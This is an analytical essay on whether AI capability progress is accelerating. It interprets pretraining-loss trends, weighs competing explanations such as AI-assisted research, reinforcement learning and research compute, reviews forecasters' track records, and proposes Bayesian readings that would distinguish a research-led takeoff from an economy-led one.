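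*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) interprets the same record as evidence that pretraining was still delivering gains.

The sevenfold ratio is partly due to a slow baseline. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At 0.022 a year, a fall of that size would take more than three and a half years, nearly all of the earlier period. OpenAI's pretraining therefore seems to have improved little for some time after GPT-4, so a return to a healthy pace would have looked like a dramatic acceleration.

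Even so, the slope matters for forecasts. OpenAI's results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the recent slope and roughly three years at the old one.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a record of pretraining loss would have shown no progress. The ECI would have reflected the gain, but it can't show which stage of training an improvement came from, so an evaluator needs both measures. Since Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in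 December, outsiders can compare two companies.

### Why a faster pace does not identify its cause

The most direct evidence for the research-led view is METR's estimate that Anthropic's index rose about twice as fast after October 2025 as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to be helping researchers if it had caused the entire doubling in the index's growth rate.

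If algorithms and training compute each accounted for half of past progress in AI capability, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double its pace. If algorithms accounted for two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments are weighted equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, and Cotra settles on an uplift of perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

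The agreement is striking, though the staff could be overestimating their gains, as people in earlier surveys probably did. If the same square-root rule held at much larger scales, the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume would make software progress 30 times as fast, near the top of their range. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

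Other explanations of the same data imply much slower future progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that progress in OpenAI's models doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the trend was fairly straight before and after. Perhaps Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later. In that case, its progress should continue at the new pace rather than keep accelerating.

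More chips could also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this cuts the share of the acceleration due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half. In one version of the model, labour has a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, so AI's share is 55% of 80%, or 44%.

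Another possible explanation for the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss is that the company applied a backlog of human ideas to a backlog of unused compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the rapid fall in loss will end when both backlogs run out, which should be visible in the loss record during 2027.

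Attributing less of the acceleration to AI's labour doesn't necessarily make an explosion less likely. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the software loop into three stages: better AI adds research labour, more labour adds research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If AI's labour caused the acceleration, the first stage is stronger than Davidson had thought. If something else did, such as reinforcement learning, then research effort has improved AI more than expected, so the third stage is stronger than he had thought.

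That argument works if the extra gains will recur. Reinforcement learning may have been a single large discovery, and a backlog can be used up only once, so neither is much evidence about the returns to the next round of research. If Tadepalli's explanation is right, better returns also account for less of the extra gains, because growth in compute is an increase in effort. Davidson himself updates only moderately towards an explosion, but strongly towards early automation of AI research. He thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the most severe compute bottlenecks but not ones that appear later.

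Ord doubts that measurements of this kind could ever show whether growth will explode. That depends on the returns over the whole course of improvement, and returns can be high at one stage and low at a later one. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but that pattern doesn't lead to a singularity.

### How well have forecasters done?

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

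Both kinds of indicator rose faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September. The revenue forecast was roughly right about the amount but about half a year too late, whereas the mathematics forecast greatly underestimated progress.

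These errors are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts, but they don't show that progress is self-reinforcing. A forecaster who underestimated a steady trend would have made the same mistakes. Todd's scores also don't show whether the optimists will be right about the next stage, since company leaders' forecasts have already been too high.

In 2025, METR ran a forecasting pilot on the acceleration of AI research, a subject closer to takeoff speed. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists early warning of such acceleration among METR's areas of work. Forecasts of acceleration are harder to score than forecasts of revenue. For example, someone who predicted in 2025 that AI progress would be at least 1.5 times as fast within 18 months would be right according to METR's estimate of 1.9, which is based on Anthropic's index alone. The same prediction would be wrong according to METR's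 estimate of 1.4, which adds other developers' models.

A useful forecasting question therefore has to name the index, the baseline period and the companies in advance. Future rounds could also ask about the order of events, such as whether job vacancies in exposed occupations will fall before or after research progress doubles. The order would be direct evidence about which view is right, and forecasters could be scored on it even if both events came earlier than anyone expected.

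### Readings that would separate the two views

The table lists what each view predicts. The research-led view predicts a strong software loop, while the economy-led view predicts that progress will follow the growth of chips, data and revenue as AI spreads through ordinary work.

| Reading | Research-led takeoff | Economy-led takeoff | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability scores | Keeps rising from one generation to the next | Fairly steady, following investment | Faster than before 2024; unclear whether still rising |
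| Progress beyond what extra research compute explains | Large and growing | Small, or soon exhausted | Disputed |
| Time between model generations | Shrinks towards a technical minimum | Changes little | No regular public figures |
| Research tests compared with ordinary-work tests | Research pulls ahead, perhaps for years | Ordinary work keeps up or leads | Mathematics and coding well ahead |
| AI companies' revenue | May lag behind capability | Grows with capability and pays for it | Growing severalfold a year |
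| Employment | Little change until late | Several visible waves of disruption | No clear change in broad figures |

Some of these readings are weaker evidence than they appear. Rapid revenue growth is compatible with a research-led takeoff, because a company can spend the money on experiments. Flat employment is also weak evidence, since Erdil and Barnett did not predict quick disruption.

Bayes' rule lets us compare readings before anyone collects them. A reading is informative if it is much more likely under one view than the other. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to each view and will look at one reading in two years. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

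| Possible reading | Chance if research-led | Chance if economy-led | Probability of research-led if it appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model passes nearly all current research tests | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Capability growth doubles again | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| Capability growth doubles again with no faster growth in research compute | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Vacancies fall sharply in several occupations before research progress doubles again | 20% | 60% | 25% | 67% |

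For the third reading, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

A near-perfect score on research tests would barely change the odds, because it is likely under both views. Someone who always backed the more probable view after checking that score would be right 55% of the time. Checking capability growth alone would raise this to 65%, and also checking research compute would raise it to 75%. Checking vacancies would give 70%, but employers might not stop hiring until well after the research readings had changed.

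The ranking depends on how often capability could speed up for other reasons. Suppose one-off discoveries like reinforcement learning are common, so that the third reading has a 30% chance of appearing even in an economy-led takeoff. Seeing it would then raise the probability of the research-led view only to 67%, and the vacancies reading would become the better test. To restore the third reading's value, an evaluator would have to check whether growth doubled a second time, which a single discovery could not explain.
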